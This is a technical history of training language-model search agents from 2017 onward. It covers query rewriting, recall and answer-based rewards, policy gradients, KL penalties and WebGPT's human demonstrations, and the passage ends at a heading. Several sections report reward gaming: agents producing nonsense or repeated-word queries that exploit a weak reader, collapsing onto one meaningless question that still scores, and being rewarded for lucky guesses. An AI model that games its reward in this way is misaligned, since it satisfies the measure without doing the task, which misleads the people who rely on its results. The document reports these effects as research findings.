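# Training language models to search and browse, from query reformulation to reasoning search agents (2017–2026)

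## How a search agent works and where its training signal can come from

A search agent is a language model that looks up information before answering a question. It writes a search query, reads the results, writes more queries if the results fall short, and then writes an answer. In 2017, the agents in this line of research were small neural networks that only reworded a question for a search engine. By 2025, they were large language models that wrote out their reasoning between searches.

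Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next word of ordinary text, but not when to search, what to type or when to stop. Learning these requires a training signal, meaning information that determines which behavior the learning algorithm makes more likely. An image classifier gets its signal easily because every training picture comes with a label, but a search agent takes many steps, and nobody has labeled most of them. Researchers have therefore had to choose where in the process to put the signal, and their choice has changed several times.

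### The loop

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents the loop in its simplest complete form. The prompt tells the model to put its reasoning, queries and answer in different tags, and the model writes until it closes a query or an answer. When it closes a query, a program sends the query to the search engine and inserts the results into the text, and the model continues writing with those results in view. When it closes an answer, the attempt ends. If it has produced neither, the program inserts a short line ("My action is not correct. Let me rethink.") and lets it continue. Each pass uses one action from a fixed budget, so the attempt ends even if the agent never answers.

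Earlier agents had access to less of their own history. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser, which the model operates one command at a time, such as a search, a click or a scroll. Before each command, the model gets a fresh written summary containing the question, the text at its current place on the page, and a few other items. It has no other memory. One command stores a quotation from the current page, and when browsing ends, the model writes its answer from the question and the stored quotations. The answer therefore rests on passages the model chose to keep, whereas in the Search-R1 loop it can draw on every result in the running text.

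This report often uses four terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scored attempts. The policy is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible next word or action. The environment is what the policy acts on, which may be a search engine, a fixed collection of documents or the live web. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with its reasoning, queries, retrieved text and final answer. The reward is the score for an attempt.

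### One question, three attempts

Answering the question "In which city was the author of the novel behind the film *Blade Runner* born?" takes two steps, or hops. The film adapts *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* by Philip K. Dick, and Dick was born in Chicago. Suppose an agent makes three attempts.

- **Trajectory A** searches for the novel behind the film, then for Dick's birthplace. It answers Chicago and quotes the sentence that gives his place of birth.
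- **Trajectory B** searches once, carelessly, and gets pages about *The Bladerunner*, a 1974 novel by Alan E. Nourse that lent the film its title and no major part of its plot. Nourse came from Des Moines. B makes no use of these pages and answers Chicago, a guess from whatever the model absorbed in pretraining.
- **Trajectory C** makes the same good searches as A and reaches a page on Dick's life. It then quotes a genuine sentence about his years in Berkeley, California, and answers Berkeley.

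A reader who wanted to trust the agent would want A. But scoring only the final answer does not distinguish A from B, and scoring only the retrieved pages does not distinguish A from C.

### Why ordinary training stops at the search engine

Engineers normally train a neural network by gradient descent. They measure the error in the output, work backwards through every operation to find how a small change in each parameter would change that error, and adjust each parameter slightly to reduce it. This requires every operation between the parameters and the error to be smooth.

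In a search agent, the chain of derivatives breaks when the model picks a word. A tiny change in the parameters shifts the word probabilities smoothly, but the query either stays the same or changes by a whole word, so the choice has no useful derivative. The chain breaks again at the search engine, which takes in a string and returns a ranked list of documents, with no derivative of the list with respect to the string. Jin and colleagues give the search engine's non-differentiability as a reason why end-to-end gradient descent cannot train a model to search.

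Often the engine also belongs to somebody else. WebGPT sent its queries to Microsoft's Bing, whose workings OpenAI's researchers could not inspect. Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2017), in *Ask the Right Questions*, chose to work under a similar restriction. Their environment was a neural question-answering system that they had trained themselves and could have trained jointly with the agent. They froze it and gave the agent no access to its parameters or gradients, because they wanted the agent to learn to deal with a system outside its control. They acknowledged that the agent loses information this way and that the feedback on each rewording is noisy, but the same method works with any source of information that accepts a question. Nogueira and Cho (2017), in *Task-Oriented Query Reformulation with Reinforcement Learning*, consider this generality the main benefit of treating the engine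 as a black box, since an agent can then learn to use it for tasks its builders never intended.

### Four places to attach a signal

One way around the obstacle is behavior cloning, which trains the model to imitate a person. Someone does the task in the agent's own environment while software records every command. The model then learns to predict each command in this recording, called a demonstration, from the situation the person was in. Ordinary gradient descent works because the recorded command serves as the label, so no gradient has to pass through the search engine. Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 demonstrations for WebGPT.

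A known weakness of copying demonstrations is that they may contain few examples of recovering from mistakes. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) illustrates this with a racing game. Around 2009 Stephane Ross, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, trained a network to imitate his own driving. He kept to the middle of the road, so the recordings held almost no examples of how to get back from the edge. Once the network drifted, it met situations it had never seen, made worse mistakes and left the track. Search agents could plausibly have the same problem, because a demonstrator who types good queries leaves few examples of what to do with a page about the wrong *Bladerunner*.

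The other three places all involve a score, and the agent learns by trial. The score can attach to the retrieved documents. Nogueira and Cho rewarded their query rewriter with recall, the share of the known relevant documents that appear among the top *K* results:

$$R@K = \frac{|D_K \cap D^*|}{|D^*|}$$

Here $D_K$ is the set of top $K$ results and $D^*$ is the set of relevant documents. Nogueira and Cho set $K$ to 40. Computing the reward requires knowing $D^*$ in advance, and they got it from the structure of their data. For a paper's title, for example, the relevant documents were the papers it cites. The reward is more fine-grained when $D^*$ is larger. Their *Jeopardy!* questions have one relevant article each, so recall is either 0 or 1, while their academic papers have about 18 on average, which allows partial credit.

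If the question has a short known answer, the score can instead be based on the agent's final answer, which a few lines of code can compare with the known answer, called the reference. Jin and colleagues use exact match, which gives 1 if the two strings agree and 0 otherwise. Buck and colleagues use token-level F1, the harmonic mean of the fraction of tokens in the agent's answer that appear in the reference and the fraction of tokens in the reference that appear in the agent's answer. If the agent answers "Chicago, Illinois" and the reference is "Chicago", these fractions are 1/2 and 1, so F1 is 2/3, while exact match gives 0.

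Many questions have no short answer to check against, so the training signal can come from judgments of answer quality instead. People compare two answers to the same question and say which they prefer, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences and score new answers. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues collected about 21,500 comparisons, trained the final reward models on around 16,000 and kept the rest for evaluation. More recently, a general language model has often judged the answers, sometimes using a list of written criteria, or rubric.

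*ARBOR* (2026), which proposes rubric-based rewards, describes outcome-only reward as the dominant approach to training search agents. This reward is computed from the final answer, with no supervision of the search. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) contrasts it with process-level rewards, which score individual queries or steps within a trajectory. Process-level rewards exist because a single reward at the end of a long search gives the model little information to learn from.

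### The policy gradient

A score alone does not say how to change the parameters, and the gradient cannot flow back from the score through the engine. The policy gradient gets around this by running the agent, scoring what it did, and making the actions in good attempts more probable and those in bad attempts less so. For a single reward at the end of each attempt, the rule is:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\big(R(\tau) - b\big)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

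The left side is the direction to move the parameters $\theta$ to raise the average reward $J$. On the right, $\tau$ is a trajectory that the policy $\pi_\theta$ produced, $R(\tau)$ is its reward, and $b$ is a baseline, typically an estimate of the expected reward on this question. The last term is the direction that makes action $a_t$ more probable in situation $s_t$. For a language model, each action is one token (a word or word fragment).

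Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives why the search engine does not appear in the formula. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each response. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms do not contain $\theta$, so their derivative is zero and they drop out. Training therefore requires the engine's results but not knowledge of how it produced them. Jin and colleagues also leave retrieved text out of the sum because it is not the model's action.

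Suppose the reward is 1 for "Chicago" and 0 for anything else, and the baseline is the average reward over the three trajectories, 2/3. A and B each get a weight of +1/3, and C gets −2/3. In the simplest versions, every token gets the weight of its trajectory. B's careless query therefore becomes more probable, just as A's good queries do, and C's good queries become less probable along with its wrong answer, "Berkeley". Over thousands of questions such errors should partly cancel, because good queries lead to right answers more often than bad ones.

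Guesses like B's are common enough to measure. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) checked 9,000 training questions against the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that much of the field searches, and found that the supporting documents for 3,321 were incomplete or absent. An agent trained with the Search-R1 method still answered 1,697 of these questions correctly at least once. Zhao and colleagues attribute this largely to the model's memory, though some answers may have come from other passages that contained the fact.

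How much harm this does depends on the baseline. For 831 of those questions, every attempt was correct, so every reward equaled the average, every weight was zero and the model learned nothing from them. The remaining 866, about a tenth of the training set, had both right and wrong attempts, so they changed the policy, possibly towards lucky guessing. Three other training methods produced between 698 and 890 questions with mixed results.

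Subtracting a baseline does not change the direction of the update on average. It reduces the noise, which is severe when rewards are mostly 0 or 1 and each question gets only a few attempts. The algorithms that recur in work on search agents differ mainly in how they estimate it:

- **REINFORCE**, from 1992, is the formula more or less as it stands. Both 2017 teams used it. Nogueira and Cho trained a small extra network to predict the reward, while Buck and colleagues averaged the rewards of several rewordings of the same question.
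- **A2C** (advantage actor-critic) and **PPO** (proximal policy optimization) both rely on a learned critic, as *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes. The critic is a second model that predicts the eventual reward from each point in the text, so different tokens can get different weights. PPO also limits each update. It compares an action's probability under the new policy with that under the policy that generated the attempt, and once the ratio has moved more than a set distance from 1 in the rewarded direction, the push stops.
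- **GRPO** (group relative policy optimization) drops the critic and uses the average reward of a group of attempts at the same question.

### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

A policy that chases reward alone can wander a long way from the fluent model it started as. If the reward comes from a reward model, it may also find text that the reward model scores highly and people dislike, a failure known as overoptimization. The usual protection is to charge the policy for drifting:

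$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0\big)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the starting model and $y$ is a piece of text sampled from the current policy $\pi_\theta$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_0(y)$ over such text. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy becomes more likely to produce text that the starting model rarely produces. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the coefficient $\beta$ as setting how much reward is needed to justify a given departure from the starting model.

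The best policy under this objective gives each text a probability proportional to the starting model's probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. If the starting model answers Chicago 10% of the time, and Chicago earns a reward of 1 while every other answer earns 0, the best policy answers Chicago about 23% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and more than 99.9% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$.

WebGPT's reinforcement learning used the penalty to keep the policy close to the behavior-cloned model and so limit overoptimization of the reward model. Jin and colleagues also include it in the Search-R1 objective, although their reward is a string comparison. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for training models that reason at length, omits the penalty because such a model may have to move far from its starting point. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, the penalty was disappearing from the training of tool-using agents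 by 2026, partly because a reward that a program can verify is much harder to overoptimize than a reward model. Lambert's own group tested a small penalty on an agent that works in a computer terminal. It made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the group set $\beta$ to zero.

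## Reinforcement learning of search queries, 2017–2021

Most search engines match the words of a query to the words of each document, so a relevant page that uses different words may not appear in the results. Researchers call this vocabulary mismatch. People deal with it by rewording the query and searching again, and Nogueira and Cho cite an estimate that 28–52% of web queries are modifications of earlier ones. The search agents of 2017 learned to reword queries in the same way.

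*Learning Representations and Agents for Information Retrieval* (Nogueira, 2019) describes an earlier agent that finds Wikipedia articles by following links instead of writing queries. It starts at a fixed category page, looks at the pages one link away, and either moves to one of them or stops and offers the current page as its answer. Nogueira first trained it to copy shortest paths to the correct page, then gave it a reward of 1 for stopping at a correct page and 0 for stopping anywhere else. On *Jeopardy!* questions, where the correct article was on average 5.8 links from the start, it did better than conventional search engines. It relied on the dense links that Wikipedia's editors had written.

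Other researchers in this period trained agents to operate web pages by clicking buttons and filling in forms, and rewarded them for completing the task. These agents mainly learned to use an interface, while the other agents in this section learned to find information.

### Recall as the reward

Nogueira and Cho's agent first sends the original query to Lucene, an open-source search engine that ranks documents with the BM25 formula. BM25 scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. The agent then chooses words for a new query from the original query and the returned documents. Older programs also took words from the first results. They assumed that the top documents were relevant and added their most characteristic words. Nogueira and Cho replaced this fixed rule with a learned one.

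A small neural network scores each candidate. It turns the original query into one vector, $\phi_a(v)$, and the candidate term with a few neighboring words into another, $\phi_b(e_i)$, and combines them:

$$P(t_i \mid q_0) = \sigma\big(U^\top \tanh(W(\phi_a(v)\,\|\,\phi_b(e_i)) + b)\big)$$

The symbol $\|$ joins the two vectors end to end. The weights $W$, $U$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. During training, the agent includes each term at random according to its probability, so it tries many different queries. Lucene runs each new query, and the reward is the recall of the top 40 documents. After training, the agent keeps every term whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold.

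Nogueira and Cho limited the agent to these candidates to make the learning problem much smaller, because they expected that learning to choose from the whole vocabulary might be too slow. As a result, the agent can never use a word that is missing from both the question and the first results. At test time the candidates came from the first 300 words of each of the top seven Wikipedia articles, the most that one graphics processor could hold. Recall was still rising at that point, whereas the older method had stopped improving.

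Training uses REINFORCE, with this cost for each query:

$$C_a = (R - \bar{R})\sum_{t \in T} -\log P(t \mid q_0)$$

$T$ is the set of terms the agent chose, $R$ is the recall it got, and $\bar{R}$ is the recall that a second small network predicted. Minimizing this loss follows the policy gradient, with $\bar{R}$ as the baseline.

In TREC-CAR, a dataset built from Wikipedia, the documents relevant to the query "Sea Turtle, Diet" are the paragraphs in the "Diet" section of the article on sea turtles. Suppose there are four such paragraphs, and the candidate terms include "jellyfish" with probability 0.2, "shell" with 0.5 and "seagrass" with 0.3. If the agent samples "jellyfish" and "shell", and the new query brings three of the four paragraphs into the top 40 results, then $R = 0.75$. If the predicted $R$ was 0.5, the weight on this attempt is $0.75 - 0.5 = +0.25$.

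For simplicity, this example applies the update directly to the number that $\sigma$ turns into a probability, with a step size of 1. That number changes by the weight times $(1 - P)$. For "jellyfish" it rises by 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, which raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.23. For "shell" it rises by 0.125, which raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.53. The number for "seagrass" does not change because the agent did not pick that word. If the same query had found only one of the four paragraphs, the weight would have been −0.25, and the probabilities would have fallen to 0.17 and 0.47.

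As with the careless query in trajectory B, "shell" gets credit here even if only "jellyfish" improved the results. The trained agent also picked common words such as "the", which Nogueira and Cho attribute to a reward that does not penalize terms that neither help nor harm the results. They built another version that chooses one term at a time, based on the terms already chosen, and decides when to stop. Its queries averaged 15 words instead of 47, and on TREC-CAR its recall was only half a point lower.

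The method can also get stuck because the agent almost never tries a term whose probability is near zero, so it rarely learns whether that term would help. In early experiments the probabilities became so extreme that the agent stopped exploring. Nogueira and Cho therefore added a small entropy bonus to the objective, which favors less extreme probabilities.

They compared the agent with several alternatives on three datasets. The table gives recall in the top 40 results, in percent.

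| Method | TREC-CAR | *Jeopardy!* | Academic papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original query in Lucene | 43.6 | 23.4 | 12.9 |
| Best older expansion method | 45.1 | 30.5 | 13.2 |
| Supervised term selection | 45.3 | 31.1 | 14.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.9 | 33.7 | 15.1 |
| Reinforcement learning oracle | 55.9 | 42.4 | 24.6 |

In the supervised variant, a program adds each candidate term to the query separately and labels it relevant if retrieval improves by more than 0.5%. A network then learns to predict these labels. This method misses words that help only in combination. To estimate the oracle score, roughly the best that term selection could achieve with this search engine, Nogueira and Cho trained the agent on small groups of test questions, for instance 100 at a time, until its reward stopped rising. They call the estimate conservative because the agent may have missed better rewrites.

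Reinforcement learning beat the competing methods on every dataset, but by less than it beat plain Lucene. On *Jeopardy!* the agent gained 10.3 points over the original query, while the best older method gained 7.1 without any training on labeled queries. On TREC-CAR, reinforcement learning beat supervised selection by 2.0 points when both used the same convolutional network, but the two methods tied at 44.1 with a simpler network. The agent also scored 8 to 10 points below the oracle on every dataset. Nogueira and Cho suspected that a good selection strategy is hard to learn, and that the agent does worse because it sees so little of how the search engine works.

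The reward shaped what the agent looked for. Given the query "Northwestern Connecticut Community College", the agent trained on *Jeopardy!* added proper nouns such as "Tunxis", which could be answers to a quiz question. The agent trained on academic papers added terms such as "library" and "arts center", which cover different aspects of the college and so retrieve more varied documents.

In *Learning to Coordinate Multiple Reinforcement Learning Agents for Diverse Query Reformulation*, Nogueira, Bulian and Ciaramita (2018) tried four other measures of ranking quality as the reward, and all gave results similar to or slightly worse than recall. Like recall, these measures all require a list of relevant documents. Nogueira and Cho had 118,000 to 585,000 training queries per dataset only because the structure of their data already provided these lists.

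### The answer as the reward

Buck and colleagues trained their agent without lists of relevant documents. The agent rewrites a question, a question-answering system answers the rewritten version, and the reward is the token-level F1 between that answer and the known answer to the original question. Researchers adopted a similar exact-match reward for reasoning search agents in 2025.

The training questions came from SearchQA, a set of more than 140,000 *Jeopardy!* clues, each paired with its answer and text snippets from Google's top results. The frozen question-answering system was BiDAF, a neural network that selects the part of a text most likely to answer a question. Buck and colleagues trained it on SearchQA and gave it the first ten snippets for each clue. Because the snippets stay the same however the agent words the question, a rewrite can only change which words BiDAF selects. The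 agent therefore does less searching than Nogueira and Cho's.

Buck and colleagues' model writes whole questions, choosing each word piece from about 16,000. A model that started from random choices would almost never produce a question worth rewarding, so it needed pretraining. Good collections of English paraphrases were scarce, so they first trained the model on United Nations documents to translate between all pairs of six languages, with one marker for the source language and another for the target. They then used it to translate from English into English.

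The model initially rewrote questions poorly. Given a question asking for the month, day and year of Super Bowl 50, it produced "What month and year goes back to the morning and year?" Further training on 1.5 million pairs of similar questions improved it, and it then rewrote the same question as "What year did superbowl take place?" Reinforcement learning began after this training.

F1 rewards short, exact answers. The answer to one clue is the state that contains the Cleveland Peninsula, northwest of Ketchikan. Given the clue with its minor words removed, BiDAF returned a passage of more than 100 tokens. The passage included the correct answer, "alaska", but the extra tokens reduced its F1 to 0.02. After training, the agent rewrote the clue as "What is name is cleveland peninsula state northwest state state state?" and BiDAF returned only "alaska", which scores 1.

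The agent could also collect some reward by sending the same meaningless question every time, because BiDAF tends to return something that looks like an answer even if the question makes no sense. Buck and colleagues often saw training collapse onto a fixed policy of this kind. An entropy bonus, as in Nogueira and Cho's system, usually prevented this, but too large a bonus could leave the agent choosing at random.

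The finished system asks BiDAF 20 rewrites of each question, and a separate network, the answer selector, picks one of the answers. Buck and colleagues trained the selector by supervised learning after they had trained the rewriter. For each training question, they collected the answers to all 20 rewrites and labeled each answer by whether its F1 was above the average for that question. They dropped questions whose rewrites all scored the same, which removed about half the data.

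The paper reports that the system beat BiDAF by 11.4 points of F1, but the test scores in its results table differ by 11.0 points, with 45.6 for the full system and 34.6 for BiDAF on the original questions. The system's answers matched the reference exactly 38.7% of the time, compared with 28.6% for BiDAF and 43.9% for people.

Much of this gain did not come from reinforcement learning. Buck and colleagues also ran the selector on rewrites from two simpler sources, so the contributions can be separated. The figures are F1 scores on the test set.

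| Source of the rewrites | One rewrite | 20 rewrites and a selector |
|---|---|---|
| Short extracts from the question | 29.0 | 42.8 |
| Paraphraser before reinforcement learning | 31.0 | 42.9 |
| Paraphraser after reinforcement learning | 36.8 | 45.6 |

Reinforcement learning improved the paraphraser's single best rewrite by 5.8 points. Before that training, its best rewrite did 3.6 points worse than the original question, so the trained agent beat the original question by only 2.2 points. With 20 attempts per question and a good way to choose among them, the paraphraser scored 42.9 before reinforcement learning and 45.6 after it. Most of the improvement therefore came from making many attempts and choosing well among them.

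### Questions that only a machine would ask

After reinforcement learning, the rewritten questions no longer resembled anything a person would write. *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a clue saying that Gandhi was deeply influenced by the count who wrote *War and Peace*. The clue appears in SearchQA as "gandhi deeply influenced count wrote war peace". Before reinforcement learning, the paraphraser turned it into "Who influenced count wrote war?" Afterwards it produced "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?"

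The trained agent began 99.8% of its top rewrites with "What is name". Buck and colleagues suggested this may be because nearly all the answers are names of some kind. The agent also repeated informative words, which gives them more weight, and often changed words to a simpler form, such as plural to singular, which makes a match with the snippets more likely. Search engines have long used both techniques. The agent also invented words, such as "densey" for "dense". BiDAF processes words partly by their letters, so it could still use them.

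Buck and colleagues tested the model's paraphrasing more formally with image captions. They had it paraphrase a caption and compared the result with other people's captions for the same picture, using BLEU, a score for overlapping words and phrases. Reinforcement learning lowered the BLEU score from 11.4 to 8.6 but improved the quality of the answers. Extra training on 150,000 duplicate questions from the website Quora raised BLEU slightly, to 11.6, and made no significant difference to the answers.

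The training objective combined the F1 reward with an entropy bonus and had no penalty for drifting from the pretrained paraphraser, so nothing in it favored natural language. Buck and colleagues also suspected that BiDAF did little language understanding and mostly ranked snippets by how well they matched the question, so an agent trained against it would rediscover document search techniques. If so, the strange queries reflect a weakness of the environment, BiDAF, as much as of the reward.

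### A better reader removes the gain

If the agent was compensating for BiDAF's weaknesses, it should help less when paired with a better reader. Nogueira and colleagues provided a test of this. They also proposed splitting the training data at random into ten parts, training a separate rewriting agent on each, and combining the results with another network, the aggregator. One motive was speed, since a search environment took between half a second and five seconds to answer a query, while a video game, a common testing ground for reinforcement learning, returns 60 frames a second. Ten agents trained in parallel took one day instead of ten days and raised F1 on SearchQA from 45.6 to 49.0.

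They then replaced BiDAF with BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text. BERT scored 69.1 on the original questions without rewriting, and adding the ten agents' rewrites did not change the score. A perfect aggregator would have reached 75.4, so some rewrites led to better answers, but the actual aggregator did not identify them. Nogueira and colleagues conjectured that the rewrites and answers alone did not contain enough information to choose between them.

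Document retrieval followed a similar course on TREC-CAR, where systems were scored by mean average precision, which rewards placing relevant documents near the top. Nogueira and Cho's single agent scored 12.8. An older query expansion method without reinforcement learning scored 35.5 once BERT reranked its results, and the ten trained agents with BERT scored 36.4. Learned queries still helped a little, but BERT's pretraining on ordinary text contributed far more.

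The benefit of using ten agents in document retrieval is uncertain. For *Jeopardy!*, Nogueira and colleagues report a score of 30.5 for ten agents without BERT, but Nogueira's thesis, a year later, reports 17.4. Both report 15.9 for the single agent.

### Copying searches made from the answers

All these agents made essentially one decision per question. Nogueira and Cho found no significant benefit in rewriting a query more than once, and Buck and colleagues' agent wrote its 20 versions without seeing the answers to any of them. In *Boosting Search Engines with Interactive Agents* (2021), Adolphs, Boerschinger and colleagues wanted agents that search, look at the results and search again. They noted that supervised learning was difficult because there was no collection of expert search sessions to copy, and that reinforcement learning is often ineffective on complex language tasks, where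 the number of possible actions is huge and useful rewards are rare.

Their solution was to have a program manufacture the sessions. The questions were real Google queries with short answers that people had found in Wikipedia, and the environment was Lucene with 13 million Wikipedia passages. An agent refines its query by adding a word. It can add the word plainly, require it, exclude it or change its weight in the ranking, and it can restrict the effect to a page's title or body. The program that builds the sessions uses the known answer as follows:

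1. It adds the answer to the question and searches only the documents that contain the answer. The words in these results show what good results look like.
2. It looks at the words in the current search results, which an agent would also be able to see. Words that also appear in the good results become candidates to add, require or boost, and the others become candidates to exclude.
3. It tries up to 100 refinements of each type, runs every one through Lucene, and keeps the refinement that gives the highest score.
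4. It repeats this until no refinement raises the score, up to a limit of 20 steps.

Adolphs and colleagues call the result a Rocchio session, after J. J. Rocchio, whose 1971 method moved a query towards the words of relevant documents and away from those of irrelevant ones. Restricting the program to visible words matters because the agent must later reproduce these moves without access to the answer.

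The score for a set of five passages $\mathcal{D}$ has three parts, and the weights that Adolphs and colleagues chose make it:

$$S = 0.2\,\mathrm{NDCG} + 0.6\,\mathrm{NDCEM} + 0.2\,\overline{\mathrm{PS}}$$

NDCG gives credit for each passage that contains the answer, with more credit for higher positions. NDCEM does the same, but only for passages from which a BERT-based reader extracts exactly the right answer. The last part is the average confidence of another BERT-based model that the passages contain an answer. With five passages, the credit for each position is about 0.34, 0.21, 0.17, 0.15 and 0.13. If the answer appears in the passages ranked first and third, the reader extracts it only from the first, and the average confidence is 0.4, then the score is 0.2 × 0.51 + 0.6 × 0.34 + 0.2 × 0.4, or about 0.39. Adolphs and colleagues combined several measures because an agent that learns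 by exploring may find ways to exploit a single one.

One of their sessions starts with a question about who won season 2 of the "great british baking show". Lucene first returns pages about the American version, for a score of 0.040. Boosting the word "final" brings up the British program, *The Great British Bake Off*, and raises the score to 0.142. Requiring "bake" in the title raises it to 0.186. Requiring "2" in the title finds the page for the second series, with the right winner, and raises the score to 0.552.

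Adolphs and colleagues generated about 299,000 such steps from 77,000 training questions, using all the types of refinement. They then trained T5, a pretrained language model from Google, to predict the next refinement from the query and the results so far. This is behavior cloning, with a program supplying the demonstrations. For comparison, they trained an agent by reinforcement learning with MuZero, an algorithm that learns to predict the consequences of its actions and plans ahead by searching through them. The agent's reward for each search was the change in the score, an early case of a step-level reward. In the *Bake Off* session, the three steps would have earned 0.102, 0.044 and 0.366.

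The table shows how often, in percent, the top passage or any of the top five contained the answer, and how often the reader gave exactly the right answer.

| Method | Top passage | Top five | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucene, one search | 28.7 | 53.8 | 28.5 |
| The same results, reranked by BERT | 44.9 | 53.8 | 41.1 |
| MuZero agent | 48.0 | 60.0 | 32.6 |
| T5 agent | 52.6 | 66.6 | 44.0 |
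| MuZero and all T5 agents together | 54.3 | 71.1 | 44.4 |
| Rocchio sessions, with the answer known | 73.7 | 88.2 | 62.4 |

The T5 agent scored highest on every measure. MuZero found more passages containing the answer than a single search did, but gave fewer exact answers than a single search with reranking. It had converged on one kind of move, boosting a word with a weight of 2. Adolphs and colleagues still called its retrieval result a milestone, reached after many design iterations. Among other things, they had to restrict its choices with a hand-written grammar and, early in training, give it hints based on the known answers.

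These results do not isolate the effect of the training signal. The T5 model had 11 billion parameters and MuZero's had 110 million, and T5 had also seen more text in pretraining. Adolphs and colleagues attribute T5's advantage to its size, its pretraining, its way of generating text and the quality of the sessions it copied. The comparison supports only the conclusion that training a large pretrained model on good examples was much easier to get working than reinforcement learning from a weak start.

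An agent trained by imitation could fail to recover from its own mistakes. One user asked for the last basketball player to go to the NBA straight from "highschool", written as one word. A T5 agent that could use every type of refinement first required results to contain that word, which removed the good pages because they spelled it as two. It could not undo the step and never recovered. The T5 agent in the table could only change the weights of words, which reorders the results without removing any, and it found the answer. Adolphs and colleagues noted that T5 had never been exposed to its own predictions in training. Ross's imitation-trained driver went off the track because of the same weakness.

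None of these training signals works for a question with neither labeled documents nor a short known answer, such as a request to explain how something works. Even when a short answer exists, checking for it is a crude test, because a passage can contain the right words without supporting the answer. Adolphs and colleagues' agents mostly filtered and reordered results, whereas people also broaden a search or rephrase it completely. Teaching an agent to do this in plain language would have required training data that nobody yet knew how to generate. Adolphs and colleagues planned to study learning from human searchers and cited WebGPT as an example.

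## Human demonstrations of browsing in WebGPT

For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues built a browser that both people and GPT-3 could operate, recorded people using it to answer questions, and trained the model to issue the same commands. Adolphs and colleagues' program had needed a known answer to build its search sessions. People don't need one, so they can demonstrate how to research a question that has no short answer by searching, opening a few pages, noting the useful passages and writing an explanation. Most of the questions in WebGPT came from ELI5, a dataset drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where users ask for plain explanations.

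### The text browser

Nakano and colleagues wanted to teach a language model the higher-level skill of using a search engine, which it can learn by imitating people. They left document retrieval to Bing, which was already good at it and covered recent pages.

Before each command, the model reads a summary of the browser's state. In an example from Nakano and colleagues, the question is how to train the neighborhood crows to bring gifts. Below the question, the summary gives the one quotation stored so far, which comes from a blog about birds. Next is a list of past actions: a search, a click on the blog, a quote and a return to the search results. The title and text of the current page follow, with the scroll position and the number of actions left, which is 96. The summary ends with a prompt for the next action, and the model continues the text by writing one of these commands:

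| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Bing and shows the results |
| Click | Opens a link, which the model identifies by its number |
| Find in page | Jumps to the next place where some text occurs |
| Quote | Stores a passage from the current page |
| Scroll down, scroll up | Moves one, two or three screens |
| Top | Returns to the top of the page |
| Back | Returns to the previous page |
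| End: answer | Stops browsing and starts the answer |
| End: nonsense or controversial | Stops without answering |

Anything else the model writes has no effect but still uses up an action. The model cannot fill in forms, a restriction that Nakano and colleagues considered relevant to safety.

The summary is the model's only memory, so the model relies on its list of past actions to know what it has already tried. In *WebCPM*, Qin, Cai and colleagues (2023) tested a Chinese-language system modeled on WebGPT with parts of its input removed. Removing past actions lowered the model's score for predicting a person's next action from 58.9 to 53.4, while removing the text of the previous screen lowered it only to 57.7.

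When the model uses the quote command, the program stores the passage only if the same text appears on the current page, so the model cannot invent a quotation. To save space, the model may write only the beginning and end of a long passage. The program also records the page's title and domain name.

Browsing stops when the model issues an end command, runs out of actions or reaches the limit on the total length of its quotations. If the model has saved at least one quotation, it then receives a final prompt with only the question and the numbered quotations, and writes its answer.

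Other programs strip each page down to its main text, number the links, replace images with their descriptions and convert PDFs to text. They also remove links to Reddit and Quora, where the model might find an answer to copy, and block any page that shares ten consecutive words with the question or the reference answer.

### Recording people at work

GPT-3 already had some of the skills the task required, since reading comprehension and composing an answer from several passages emerge from pretraining, as Nakano and colleagues point out. But it had never seen the format of the browser's commands, so it could not use the browser. Reinforcement learning from that starting point would probably have been difficult because random attempts almost never earn a reward, a problem that Buck and colleagues avoided by pretraining their question rewriter.

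Nakano and colleagues therefore gave their demonstrators a graphical version of the browser, with buttons and a normal page layout. With two exceptions, the demonstrators saw the same information as the model and could take the same actions, because the model cannot learn to reproduce a decision that depended on information missing from its input. The interface did not show the list of past actions, because people remember what they have done. It also let people scroll only one screen at a time, as they normally would, and the team merged repeated scrolls into a single command afterwards.

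WebGPT's training data included 6,209 demonstrations, of which 5,711, or 92%, answered ELI5 questions. Another 143 answered questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. The rest covered school science questions, questions people wrote while trying out the model, and requests to fact-check an answer.

Collecting demonstrations did not suit ordinary crowdwork, which consists of quick, repetitive tasks. A demonstration took about 15 minutes on average, so the full set represents roughly 1,550 hours of work. Nakano and colleagues hired 56 contractors after a paid trial and paid them by the hour. Most had at least an undergraduate degree. The five most active contractors produced about half of the project's data, counting both demonstrations and the answer comparisons collected later. The model may therefore have learned much of its browsing behavior from a few people.

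### Copying the commands

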